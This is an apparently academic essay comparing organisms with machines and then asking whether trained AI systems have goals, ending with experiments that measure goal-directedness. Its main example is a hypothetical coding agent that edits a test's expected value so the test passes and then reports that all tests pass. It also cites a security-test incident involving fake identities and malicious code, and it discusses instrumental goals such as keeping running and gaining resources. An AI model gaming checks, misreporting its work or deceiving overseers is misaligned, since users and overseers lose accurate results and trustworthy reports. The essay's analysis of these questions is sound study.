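Nicholson made the fullest modern case against the machine conception in his 2013 paper, where he lists eleven differences between organisms and machines. The differences concern who controls and maintains the system, how its parts relate to the whole, and what keeps it in existence.

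| Topic | Point of difference | Organism | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control and upkeep | Whose ends it serves | Its own | Its maker's or user's |
| | Who organises and produces it | Itself | Its maker |
| | Who maintains and repairs it | Itself | Maker or user |
| | Who determines what its parts are for | Itself | Maker or user |
| | Who sets the standard for working properly | Itself | Maker or user |
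| Parts and whole | What has a function | Only the parts | The parts and the whole |
| | Properties of the parts | Depend on the whole | Independent of the whole |
| | Which comes first | The whole | The parts |
| | Effect of division | Unity survives | Unity suffers |
| Persistence | Material | Constantly replaced | Stays the same |
| | Operation and existence | Depend on each other | Independent |

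Nicholson thinks the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic purposiveness underlies all the other differences between organisms and machines. For example, an organism has to keep replacing its parts because it serves its own upkeep, whereas a machine's parts can be stored until someone assembles them.

The five rows about control and upkeep nearly restate that difference. Most of the others are more informative, because researchers can check them without first deciding whose ends a system serves. Nicholson cites the neurologist Kurt Goldstein, who treated soldiers with brain injuries from the First World War. Goldstein found that they withdrew to a narrower range of activities and reorganised their remaining abilities to manage those activities. A growing animal also has to stay alive while its body forms, whereas an engine can't run until someone has put it together. The human heart,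 for example, starts beating while it is still a simple tube.

Some of the rows have exceptions. The proteins at the centre of the eye's lens last a lifetime, so an organism doesn't replace all its material. A bacterium can divide and remain whole, but cutting a mouse in half kills it. These exceptions matter little if the list, like Kant's, describes what organisms are typically like.

Someone might also object that an engine metabolises its fuel, since it takes in matter and gives off waste. Nicholson replies that this badly underestimates how much of an organism is involved in metabolism. An engine burns petrol but doesn't use any of it to make new parts for itself.

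### A good method and a bad theory

Biologists have learned a great deal by treating organisms as machines, and Nicholson has to explain why a theory he considers false has been so useful. He distinguishes the comparison's heuristic role, as a tool for investigation, from its theoretical role, as an account of what organisms are. Biologists can study a kidney as a machine because, considered separately from the body, it resembles one: it does not make or repair itself unaided, and it serves the body it belongs to. The body as a whole serves nothing further, so the resemblance does not extend to it.

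Nicholson adds that the method works better the more specialised an organism's parts have become. In an early embryo, the whole embryo still carries out every function, which is why Driesch could not explain it as a machine. An adult's organs have separate jobs that biologists can study one at a time.

If the parts of organisms resemble machines whether or not the whole is one, success in studying the parts can't show that the whole is a machine. But Nicholson goes too far when he claims that successful mechanical investigations don't lead to successful mechanical explanations. The heart, vessels and valves explain how blood circulates, which is something the whole body does, though they don't explain how the body produces and renews those parts.

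Nicholson also warns against using the comparison to teach. Molecular biologists routinely call large groups of proteins "molecular machines", and Michael Behe, a leading proponent of intelligent design, takes the term literally. Behe reasons that machines have designers and cells contain machines, so cells have a designer. Nicholson thinks biologists have supplied Behe's premise. That risk may be a good reason to choose words carefully, but it isn't evidence about what cells are. Someone who accepts the word "machine" can answer Behe by denying that every machine needs a designer.

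Nicholson concedes that if biologists engineered an organism from scratch, and it then organised, produced, maintained and regenerated itself, it would act on its own behalf and by its own norms, despite having a human maker. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced that they had put a synthetic copy of a natural genome into an existing cell. Nicholson does not count this as engineering an organism from scratch, because they had not made the rest of the cell.

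### Inside the cell

Nicholson (2019), in *Is the cell really a machine?*, offers a separate argument, about the physical conditions inside cells. He attributes four properties to machines:

1. Anyone with the parts list and the blueprint could build any number of nearly identical copies.
2. A machine's operation is tightly constrained, so people can predict and control it.
3. It is highly efficient because it goes through the same steps in every cycle.
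4. People can stop it and examine its parts without damaging its structure.

He argues that cells are too fluid and too subject to chance to fit this description. Some of his best evidence comes from motor proteins, which carry cargo along tracks inside the cell. They get their energy by splitting ATP, the cell's main fuel molecule. Splitting one ATP molecule releases only about ten times the energy of the random jostling that a protein constantly receives from the molecules around it. In one set of measurements, the motor protein myosin moved anywhere from 5 to 30 nanometres on a single ATP. Textbooks, by contrast, often show motor proteins striding, with each step driven by a "power stroke" like that of a piston.

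The rival explanation is the Brownian ratchet, in which random jostling moves the protein and ATP only biases the direction. Suppose the protein has resting places 8 nanometres apart, and from each one the nearest barrier is 2 nanometres away on the right and 6 on the left. ATP makes the protein switch between a state in which these barriers affect it and one in which they don't. While the barriers are off, it drifts left or right with equal chance. When they return, it slides into the resting place on its side of the barrier. A drift of 3 nanometres to the right therefore takes it to the next resting place, while the same drift to the left only returns it to where it started, so over many cycles it moves to the right.

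Nicholson favours the ratchet but admits the dispute is unsettled and that many motors may combine both mechanisms. There is good evidence that some do. In 2007 Katsuyuki Shiroguchi and Kazuhiko Kinosita reported that myosin V, which has two "legs", tilts the attached leg forward like a lever, while the free leg moves randomly until it reaches the next site.

Many proteins also lack the fixed shapes expected of machine parts. Estimates from amino-acid sequences suggest that about half of all mammalian proteins have a stretch of more than 30 amino acids with no stable structure, and that up to a quarter have no stable structure at all. Nicholson cites a more directly observed case, lymphotactin, a protein that switches back and forth between two completely different shapes. Proteins can also be unspecific in what they do. The enzyme methane monooxygenase, for example, acts on 150 substances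 besides methane.

Finally, Nicholson argues that many groups of proteins have no fixed membership. The complexes that pass signals through a cell often hold together for seconds or less, and the cell can chemically modify the proteins in them at many sites. A receptor with ten such sites, each either modified or not, would have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible forms. Larger structures can be just as fluid. The Golgi complex, which processes proteins for export, breaks up into small sacs if material stops flowing in and swells if material stops flowing out.

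This evidence counts strongly against picturing the cell as clockwork, though less so for some parts than others, since Nicholson grants that functions such as catalysis need proteins with well-defined shapes. It is much weaker evidence that cells differ from everything people can build. In 1994 French physicists built a working Brownian ratchet, which moved tiny beads in one direction when they switched an electric field on and off. The evidence also does not support Nicholson's claim about purposes. A whirlpool is as fluid as a cell but has no purposes of its own, and a rigid device that constantly rebuilt itself would have them by the standard of his 2013 paper.

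### Redefining the machine

Bongard and Levin (2021), in *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines*, agree that organisms differ from clocks and steam engines. They reply that newer machines differ from them too, and take on Nicholson's four properties:

- Engineers now often specify a learning or evolutionary procedure and let it produce a machine too complex for anyone to have specified directly.
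- Robots that come out of such procedures often do what their designers asked in ways that nobody expected.
- Evolved machines tend to be inefficient, with duplicated parts whose jobs overlap.
- Taking a modern machine apart may reveal little about how it works, because its behaviour depends on connections among its parts and with other technology.

The replies about blueprints, prediction and efficiency are good. The last reply addresses only half of Nicholson's point, because he also argued that a machine survives being stopped. An engineer may not understand a neural network by inspecting its connections, but can still save it to a disk and run it again a year later.

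Bongard and Levin concede that organisms differ from present machines in one way. An animal's organs and cells pursue their own goals, in the sense that they correct disturbances, and they sometimes compete with one another. For instance, a tadpole's face can rearrange itself into a frog's even when its parts start in abnormal positions. Few machines have parts like this, and robots rarely suffer from anything like cancer, in which parts stop serving the whole. Bongard and Levin regard the difference as temporary because they expect engineers to build machines out of active, goal-seeking components.

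Joshua Bongard and Michael Levin propose redefining a machine as a system that increases, and at least partly automates, an agent's ability to change the world. Such a system results from rational design, evolution or both, and people can control it by physical intervention, signals or persuasion. The definition explicitly includes domesticated plants and animals.

This definition keeps more of Nicholson's view than it appears to, because a machine still serves an agent, as Nicholson himself says domestic animals do. The important change is that a machine can now also have ends of its own. Nicholson's table puts a system's own ends and other people's ends in separate columns, but the same animal can serve both. A sheepdog, for example, helps the shepherd move sheep and also seeks food for itself.

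Levin, in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, rejects the question of what living things really are. He holds that "nothing is anything", and that calling something a machine only proposes a way of dealing with it. In his view, an orthopaedic surgeon should treat a patient's body as a mechanical device, but a psychotherapist should not. *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down* (2025) is similarly pragmatic and discusses where particular machine metaphors help or fail.

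Levin's best support comes from flatworms, which can regrow missing parts. Their cells maintain patterns of voltage that help determine what grows back after an injury. Researchers have altered these patterns and produced worms that keep regenerating with two heads, although their DNA is unchanged. This strongly supports the approach of looking for a stored target and trying to change it, instead of controlling every gene. The result also complicates Nicholson's claim that organisms set their own norms, because the worm's tissues restore a form that an experimenter chose.

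But Levin's view still leaves the question of what things are like. Training works on a dog and fails on a mechanical clock because a dog has a nervous system that learns, so a method's success is evidence about the thing itself as well as about the person using the method. It also matters what someone wants to know. A farmer may control a pig well by treating it as a machine and still be wrong about whether anything matters to the pig.

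### Xenobots

Bongard, Levin and their colleagues have also built xenobots, which are hard to classify. They are named after *Xenopus laevis*, the African clawed frog. In work published in 2020, an evolutionary algorithm tested different arrangements of simulated skin and heart-muscle cells, kept those that moved fastest and varied them further. The researchers then used microsurgery to build the best designs from frog embryo cells.

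The contracting heart muscle pushed the xenobots along. They had no nerve cells, and nobody had altered their DNA, so their way of moving came from their new shape and arrangement of tissues. Bongard and Levin point out that this reverses ordinary programming, in which people change a machine's behaviour by changing its software. The xenobots could close wounds but didn't eat, and lived for about ten days on yolk stored in their cells.

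In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Levin and Bongard reported that another kind of xenobot could make more of its own kind. These xenobots were balls of about 3,000 skin cells that swam by beating tiny hairs. The researchers put 12 of them in a dish with about 60,000 loose frog cells. As the balls swam, they pushed loose cells into piles. Within five days, piles of at least about 50 cells could grow into new balls that also swam. The researchers moved these to a dish with fresh cells, where some made piles in turn. But the offspring became smaller, and the process stopped after at most two rounds.

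The group then used an evolutionary algorithm to find a better shape for the first generation. The algorithm produced a C shape, which gathered cells more effectively and extended the process to at most four rounds. The offspring were still balls, so they did not inherit the new shape.

The xenobots gather existing cells and do not make new ones, much as the magnetic robots added ready-made bars. Unlike a bar, though, each cell maintains itself and, in a suitable pile, helps to form a new body. The experiment also doesn't show that xenobots have the goal of reproducing. They could produce piles just by swimming in a dish full of loose cells, as a person walking through dry leaves pushes some into heaps. It would be evidence of a goal if they searched for cells when there were few, or changed course when someone moved the cells.

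### Machines without living parts

Xenobots get most of their lifelike abilities from frog cells, so they are weak evidence about what other machines can do. Soft robots, self-repairing materials and software produced by machine learning are better tests of Nicholson's list.

In one study that Bongard and Levin cite, a damaged soft robot could recover faster by changing its body's shape than by learning a new way to move. In 2001 Scott White's group at the University of Illinois made a plastic containing tiny capsules of liquid. When a crack broke the capsules, the liquid flowed into the crack and hardened, restoring up to 75 per cent of the plastic's toughness, though each capsule could do this only once. In a trained neural network, the effect of any one connection depends heavily on the rest.

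| Mark of an organism | Soft robot | Self-repairing plastic | Learned software | Xenobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces its working parts | No | No | No, engineers run the training and supply the hardware | Its cells make their own molecules |
| Repairs itself | Can work around some damage | Yes, until the capsules run out | Usually needs retraining | Closes wounds |
| What a part does depends on the whole | To some extent | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
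| Must keep operating to exist | No | No | No | Yes |

Bongard and Levin are therefore right that several of Nicholson's contrasts describe older machines better than newer ones. Repair and the dependence of parts on the whole no longer separate organisms from everything people make. But the non-living examples still don't produce their own working parts, and all of them can stop without falling apart. Those differences matter most to Nicholson's account of purposes.

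### Facts, words and research strategy

Parts of this dispute are factual. Researchers can track a motor protein's legs to study whether it works by a power stroke, a ratchet or both. They can also observe whether a system rebuilds itself. In the 1930s the biochemist Rudolf Schoenheimer fed rats food marked with heavy isotopes and found that much of the marked material became part of their tissues within days, whereas a car's petrol leaves as exhaust and does not become part of its pistons.

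The two sides already agree on many such facts. Nicholson (2014), in *The machine conception of the organism in development and evolution*, rejects the idea that genes contain a computer program for building the body. Bongard and Levin also say that DNA is not a program for anatomy. They do think it is a program for protein sequences, and Nicholson accepts that genes specify those sequences.

There is also a real disagreement about research strategy, which a contest could test. One team would try to make an injured animal regrow a chosen structure by altering genes and molecules one by one, and another by changing the signals that affect the tissue's target form. The team that succeeded more reliably with fewer interventions would win. Levin expects the second approach to do better on many problems of regeneration. That result would give biologists good reason to use it, but Nicholson could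 accept the result without changing his view of what organisms are, because he already distinguishes useful methods from true theories.

The remaining disagreement is about words. Suppose a company makes a cell that produces all its own working parts, dies if its metabolism stops, and cleans up oil for the company's customers. Nicholson would call it an organism that people have put to use, while Bongard and Levin would call it a machine. No experiment on the cell could settle this, because both sides could agree about everything it does and how it does it.

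Their choice of words doesn't affect whether the cell has goals of its own. As Nicholson uses the word "machine", an artefact that acquired its own purposes would no longer be one. "No machine has purposes of its own" would therefore remain true whatever engineers built, so it can't be a reason for denying that a particular artefact has such purposes.

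## Whether trained AI systems have goals of their own

Whether an artefact counts as a machine doesn't settle whether it has goals, so it helps to look at what a particular artefact does. Suppose a programmer has a program that calculates delivery dates. Ten tests each give the program an order and compare its answer with the correct date, and three fail. She types "make the tests pass" to a coding agent and goes to lunch. The agent consists of a language model and a simpler program that runs the model in a loop. The model writes a command, and the simpler program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

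The agent runs the tests, reads the error messages and corrects a mistake about leap years, after which nine tests pass. The tenth still fails after two more changes. The agent then opens the test file, replaces the expected date with the date the program produces, runs everything again and reports that all ten tests pass.

The agent's behaviour meets the behavioural definition of goal-directedness, since the agent kept going after failures and changed its method. But the programmer wanted correct delivery dates and didn't get them, so anyone who credits the agent with a goal has to say what the goal was and whose it was.

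### Where the goal could be

Developers make such an agent in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's connections until it predicts the next word well across an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and developers adjust the connections further to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Prompting adds text, such as the programmer's instruction, without changing the connections.

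Each stage suggests a different goal: predicting the next word, getting a high score or following the prompt. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks we can best predict a sufficiently complex language model by ascribing to it the goal of accurate text prediction. That goal suits a model that has only been pretrained, but it doesn't tell us whether the coding agent will repair the program or alter the test. It is also doubtful that the agent's goal is a high score, because nobody is scoring it while it works for the programmer. Past scores may explain the agent's tendencies even if it doesn't now pursue a high score, much as its ancestors' success in reproducing explains an animal's appetite.

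### Goals that somebody else supplied

Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that an algorithm either acts on behalf of a person or organisation or doesn't act at all. Training makes this hard to see because the objective is so broad and indirect, but people still chose it. Like Weber and Varela, Jaeger traces an organism's own goals to autopoiesis. He accepts that software could imitate autopoiesis, but points out that today's language models don't. In his view, the coding agent is the programmer's tool, and altering the test is a fault in the tool.

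Yet neither the programmer nor the developers wanted the test altered. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, surveys two ways such a mismatch can arise. Developers may reward a poor substitute for what they want, such as passing tests instead of working programs. Or they may reward the right thing, but the system learns to pursue something else that coincided with it during training. Jaeger can reply that a car with bad steering has no goal of veering left. The comparison is weak, because a car doesn't look for another way left when something blocks it. Still, he is right that a goal doesn't become the agent's own just because nobody else wanted it.

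Fourie adds his own explanation, drawn from Aristotle. A natural thing has a source of change within itself, whereas an artefact depends on people for its organisation and its ends. A wooden bed can burn, but only because it is wood. Once someone has imposed an end, though, other things become necessary for reaching it, as a house requires bricks and beams. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity. Fourie uses it to explain instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help with something else. If the agent has to make the tests pass, it needs access to the files, even if no one listed access as a goal.

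The case of the tenth test shows that "necessity" is often too strong, since the agent could have repaired the program instead. Fourie explains this part of the case better. Developers, companies and users impose ends at different levels, and these ends can conflict. Training may have rewarded passing tests while the programmer wanted correct dates. He also allows for accidents, in which separate causes combine in a way nobody planned.

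But hypothetical necessity can't show that the agent's main end is imposed, because, as Fourie acknowledges, it applies to organisms too. A bird needs wings to fly, regardless of where the end of flying came from. His conclusion about AI therefore depends on his assumption that an artefact's ends always come from outside it. Dennett's example of the sleeper and her robot challenges that assumption.

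### An agent with nothing of its own to maintain

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, concede that functionalists can comfortably call language models agents. They reach a different verdict by applying the three conditions that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in 2009:

- **Individuality.** It is unclear what the system would be. It might be the text passing through, the network or the hardware, which works in the same way whatever it is computing. People build and maintain all of them.
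- **Normativity.** The model is not at risk of falling apart if it does badly, and the measure of error in its training came from outside.
- **Asymmetry.** A prompt sets the model going, so it mostly reacts. But an agent's output becomes part of its later input, which partly makes it the source of what it does.

They compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and leaves himself notes and photographs instead. As evidence that models lack norms of their own, they say that a model can find mistakes in its earlier output when asked, but never notices them unprompted. This no longer describes coding agents well, since they go back to work after a failed test without being asked. Models trained to reason at length also often correct an earlier step.

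Barandiaran and Almendros can answer that the agent still has nothing at stake, since it will exist tomorrow whether the tests pass or fail. The underlying disagreement is over whether an agent's norms have to come from maintaining itself. They accept that habits, as well as metabolism, can provide such norms. Suppose the coding agent keeps a file of notes between jobs, including an instruction to run the tests before every change. If the agent follows that instruction and copies it into each new version of the file, the practice helps to keep itself going. One routine is far from the web of habits they have in mind, and the programmer can delete the file. But a richer set of routines might meet more of their conditions, so their verdict applies to systems built in a certain way, not to everything that contains a language model.

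They also describe the network as blocks of operations that blindly transform their input. That is accurate, but it can't settle the question, because neural mechanisms of some sort produce our own utterances too, as Frankish (2024) points out in *What are large language models doing*.

*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) takes the opposite position, claiming that agentic systems generate and maintain their own goals and even describing them as autopoietic circuits. The coding agent does set itself tasks, such as finding the source of the leap-year error, but it does so to carry out the programmer's instruction. Its loop produces new plans but not the model or the computer, so "autopoietic" is the wrong word.

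### Goals that belong to a character

In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. The text used in pretraining is full of people who want things, and a model that predicts such text well can continue in the manner of any of them. In one of their examples, a chatbot plays twenty questions. A person would think of an object at the start and stick to it, but the chatbot never settles on one, so if the user regenerates its last reply, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

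The coding agent may likewise have no goal of its own and may only be continuing a story about a programmer who can't get the last test to pass. The goal of passing the tests would then belong to the character, as Macbeth's ambition belongs to Macbeth and not to the actor. A prompt about a scrupulous engineer might have led to a different ending.

Unlike an actor playing Macbeth, who kills nobody, the agent really did change the file. Shanahan and his colleagues can accept this, and they warned that a chatbot playing a dangerous character could do real harm if it had access to the right tools. Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for their view. If training rewards every attempt that passes the tests, it can strengthen the same tendency in all the characters that the model plays. Attributing a tendency to the character doesn't explain it if it persists under nearly every description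 of the character, though the role-play view does explain well a tendency that disappears when the description changes slightly. The view may therefore be right about some of a model's apparent goals and wrong about others.

### Training as a kind of selection

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that training can confer functions much as natural selection does. In both, a system and its environment affect each other, and feedback determines which of the system's features persist and which change. On this view, if part of a coding agent's network responds to mistakes about dates, and training preserved that part because the response led to success, then detecting such mistakes is that part's function.

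A follower of Millikan might object that trained networks don't reproduce, since developers usually adjust one network repeatedly. Butlin admits that the analogy is imperfect. But copying mattered to Millikan's theory because it lets us explain why a feature exists by what earlier instances of it did, and learning lets us explain features in the same way.

It is harder to say what training selected *for*. The test used for hearts, which involves imagining pumping and thumping separately, also works here. If the agent could alter tests during training and still get full marks, training favoured passing the tests by any means. If the developers scored its work with a hidden copy of the tests, altering the visible ones earned nothing, and training favoured writing programs that pass the original tests. If the agent never had a chance to alter a test, its training history doesn't determine which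 of these was selected for, just as Dretske thought nothing could determine what his bacterium's magnets represent.

Butlin thinks a system can have a function without having a goal. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, learned from correctly labeled pictures. Its function is to classify pictures, but its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, so it can't learn to do one thing for the sake of another. For Butlin, a system has goals if it learned to produce its outputs because they contribute to success over a whole series of steps.

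One method that he discusses, Q-learning, shows how this can happen. The system keeps an estimate, Q, of how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After an action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(next) − Q(now)

where R is the immediate reward, Q(now) is the estimate for the action just taken, Q(next) is the estimate for the best action available afterwards, and γ makes later rewards count for slightly less.

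Suppose a simple system reads an error message, which brings no reward, and then makes a correction that passes the tests, which brings a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Both estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment covers half the difference. On the first attempt, the estimate for reading stays at 0 and the estimate for correcting rises to 0.5. On the second attempt, the estimate for reading also rises, because reading leads to a correction that now has a positive estimate. The difference for reading is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so its new estimate is 0.225.

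In pretraining, the model predicts the next word of a text that already exists, and its guesses don't change the text. Butlin therefore concluded that a model with only this training is not an agent. The coding agent has also been trained on tasks in which its commands change what it reads next. Developers commonly use a cruder method than Q-learning for this training, making every step of a successful attempt more likely. That is probably enough for Butlin to count it as an agent, since he accepts a method that judges actions only by the total reward that followed them.

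A system that learned by imitation is the most awkward case for Butlin. Barandiaran and Almendros describe how DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used a large model to generate about 800,000 examples of reasoning and then trained smaller models on them. A small model trained this way might learn to imitate everything the coding agent does, including altering the test. On Butlin's account, only the original would have a goal, because imitation is not itself sensitive to what each step leads to.

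Butlin accepts this consequence, as Millikan does for the duplicate made by lightning. His position is consistent, but it makes his theory a poor guide for the programmer, because either system would spoil the programmer's tests. His theory also conflicts with Jaeger's view less than it seems to, since Butlin says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. He has found a difference in how systems come to act as they do. Jaeger could accept this difference and still deny that the coding agent has goals as organisms do.

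### Goals by degrees and by interpretation

Dung thinks that asking whether a system is an agent obscures too much about how systems differ, so he proposes comparing them on five dimensions. The last column applies his criteria to the coding agent.

| Dimension | What counts towards it | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking the same states in many situations | Considerable, if it pursues passing tests on other jobs too |
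| Autonomy | Starting by itself, and relying on learning | Needs a prompt, but has learned most of what it uses |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without human help | Changes files, but only inside a computer |
| Planning | Taking steps now for the sake of later ones | Many connected steps |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on its own reasons | Disputed |

A low score on one dimension of agency doesn't rule out being an agent. Dung gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes. Such a person has little efficacy but is plainly still an agent.

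A critic can object that Dung's profile avoids the original question. His basic kind of goal-directedness follows Dennett, and Jonas would say that five scores don't show whether anything matters to the agent. Dung could answer that the scores are still informative because they show, for example, that giving a chatbot tools increases its efficacy without making it better at reflecting on its reasons.

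The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman use interpretationism, the family of views that includes Dennett's, to examine what ChatGPT wants. On this approach, we can't tell what the coding agent wants from one incident alone. We also have to ask what it would do in other circumstances.

| If the agent wants | And nobody can edit the tests | And one test expects a wrong date |
|---|---|---|
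| The tests to pass | It adds special cases that produce the expected answers | It makes the program give the wrong date |
| Correct delivery dates | It keeps looking for the fault or admits failure | It reports the bad test |
| The programmer's approval | It depends on whether she is likely to read the code | It depends on whether she is likely to notice |

A slight change in the wording of a prompt can change what a language model does, so perhaps no interpretation fits its behavior well across many prompts. An interpretationist can allow some exceptions, as Dennett did for the row of dots, but if there are too many, there is no goal to find. On this view, whether an agent has a goal depends partly on how consistent it is, which experimenters can measure.

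Some philosophers also consider a system's internal states. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation, and they treat dispositions to act as a separate question. This separation is sensible because a model could represent the correct delivery date without being disposed to give it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models cannot plausibly have the intentions required for their words to have literal meaning. If they are right, the agent's report that all ten tests pass is not strictly a claim, and we shouldn't treat anything it writes about its aims as testimony. But the agent's change to the test file can be evidence of what it was steering towards even if the change has no meaning.

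### Responsibility and welfare

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that AI systems can't be morally responsible because people set the goals that the systems ultimately serve. She imagines an app that monitors mental health and, when unsure, overestimates the risk that a user will harm themselves. Overestimating makes sense only because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. If the app fails, the designers are responsible, and perhaps also the medical professionals who thought it suitable for the patient. In the coding case, whoever rewarded the agent for passing tests by any means would be responsible, and the programmer would be partly responsible if she used the result without checking it.

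Popa's conclusion is reasonable, but the origin of the goal is not the best reason for it. A soldier who adopts an order as his own may still be to blame for carrying it out. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, takes responsibility to mean that praise, blame or punishment is appropriate. Blaming the coding agent seems to be appropriate only to the extent that it can understand what it did wrong, which matters more than where its goal came from. The developers would not be excused if the agent had its own goals, since dogs have goals and their owners can still be liable for a bite.

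Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, points out that a corporation can own property, sign contracts and appear in court, although philosophers disagree about whether it is a moral agent. Legislators could in principle give an AI system the same legal status without deciding whether it has genuine goals. Fourie thinks this deserves consideration because some incidents are hard to attribute to a particular person. He cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, during a security test, created fake identities and tried to get someone to approve malicious code. But a court that can't identify a responsible employee may still be able to hold the company liable, and Fourie accepts that existing forms of agency will be enough for some cases.

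Welfare depends more directly on whether anything matters to the system. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin defines sentience as the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad, and says this is arguably sufficient for a being's interests to count morally. The coding agent could have goals in his earlier sense without any such experience. A low score in training changes its connections, but that change alone doesn't show that anything felt bad.

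Some philosophers hold that satisfying a desire benefits whoever has it, even if they feel nothing. This view and interpretationism together would imply that the agent is slightly better off when the tests pass. Many people will find that implausible. They can avoid the conclusion by requiring more for something to count as a genuine desire, or by denying that every satisfied desire is a benefit.

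### Safety and instrumental goals

The programmer's tests are just as useless whether the agent had a genuine goal or only behaved as if it had one. To predict and guard against its next action, she needs to know what it steers towards and how it responds to obstacles. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervening on a system to test whether it has a mechanism that stores a goal or only appears to have a goal. The difference matters for safety because developers might be able to find and change a stored goal. Finding one still wouldn't show whose goal it is, since a thermostat also stores its target temperature.

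An argument that Steve Omohundro made in 2008 and Nick Bostrom developed in 2012 doesn't require genuine goals either. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A capable system steers towards some outcome over many steps.
2. For a wide range of outcomes, it helps to keep running, to keep one's access and to gain resources.
3. A system that is good at reaching outcomes tends to take steps that help.
4. It will therefore tend to do these things, whichever outcome it is steering towards.

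This argument requires the system to find the helpful steps and have a use for them, but the outcome need not matter to the system or be its own idea. An agent that needs another ten minutes to repair a program gains little from collecting resources, while one that runs a business for a year might gain a lot. Fourie therefore suggests shortening the period over which systems plan, a precaution that would make sense whether or not their goals are genuine.

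A follower of Jonas might object that a system without needs wouldn't keep any end for long. An animal needs food however its situation changes, whereas the coding agent's target came from a prompt and no longer affects what it does once the job is over. Jaeger says that machines have no intrinsic drive to preserve themselves. If their ends are so temporary, instrumental goals may have nothing to serve.

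But a thermostat has no needs, and it can keep the same target for twenty years. An end can be stable because of how people built a system or because they keep giving it the same instruction. The end also has to last only as long as the task, and an agent could do damage within a single task. Still, the objection is right that part of the coding agent's target is in text, which is easy to change. An instruction in a file that the agent reads while looking for the fault might redirect it, whereas no text could stop a hungry animal from needing food.

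## Experiments on goal pursuit in AI systems

The coding agent made all ten tests pass, but it could have done so while pursuing any of several goals, or none. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by changing the agent's instructions, its surroundings or its neural network and observing what it does. Two groups have turned this idea into formal tests.

### Acting differently when actions have different effects

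In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. For example, a firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues use the example of a rock that blocks a pipe as well as a valve does to show that a good result can be an accident. The rock happens to be the right size, and it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

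Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It ends up on the side it chose three times in four, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

because it sometimes slips left when the cheese is there. Choosing left gives only 0.3. An experimenter can then change the ice or the cheese and let the mouse learn the new conditions over many trials.

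| Cheese is on the right | Mouse ends up where it chose | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 75% of the time | Right |
| 10% | 75% | Left |
| 90% | 25% | Left, in order to slip right |
| 10% | 25% | Right, in order to slip left |

By this definition, a mouse that switches as the table predicts is an agent, but one that has only learned to run right is not, even though both behave identically under the original conditions. The experimenter can also separate ends from means by making the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. The mouse would then have no reason to adjust to the ice, so reaching a particular square was only a means of getting cheese.

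Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so it fails the test. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, whose connections stop changing when training ends.

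This seems to support the view that a machine's goals belong to its makers, but the test does not separate machines from organisms. Ashby's homeostat found new settings after an experimenter reversed a connection, so it arguably passes without its designer's help. A single *E. coli* cell probably fails, since it keeps swimming towards chemicals even when they are useless as food. A coding agent may pass in some situations even though its connections are fixed, because it reads the results of its commands and can try a different command when one stops working.

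The verdict also depends on which variables the researchers include in their model. If they left out the cheese, they would conclude that the mouse's goal was to reach a certain square.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) develop a numerical measure based on Dennett's intentional stance. In their example, a mouse can see some cheese, which is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. To test the idea that the mouse wants cheese, they construct one prediction for each level of skill a cheese-seeking mouse might have, and make each prediction as random as possible in other respects. The best-fitting prediction is that the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8.

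The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to what the mouse actually did, minus the same average for a coin toss:

(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because its behaviour depends on the cheese just as much. A mouse that always runs right, wherever the cheese is, scores 0.

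MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated world where an agent had to reach a corner while wind sometimes blew it towards a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made more of the agent's moves random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the agent still performed as well as possible, because a larger target is easier to reach by accident.

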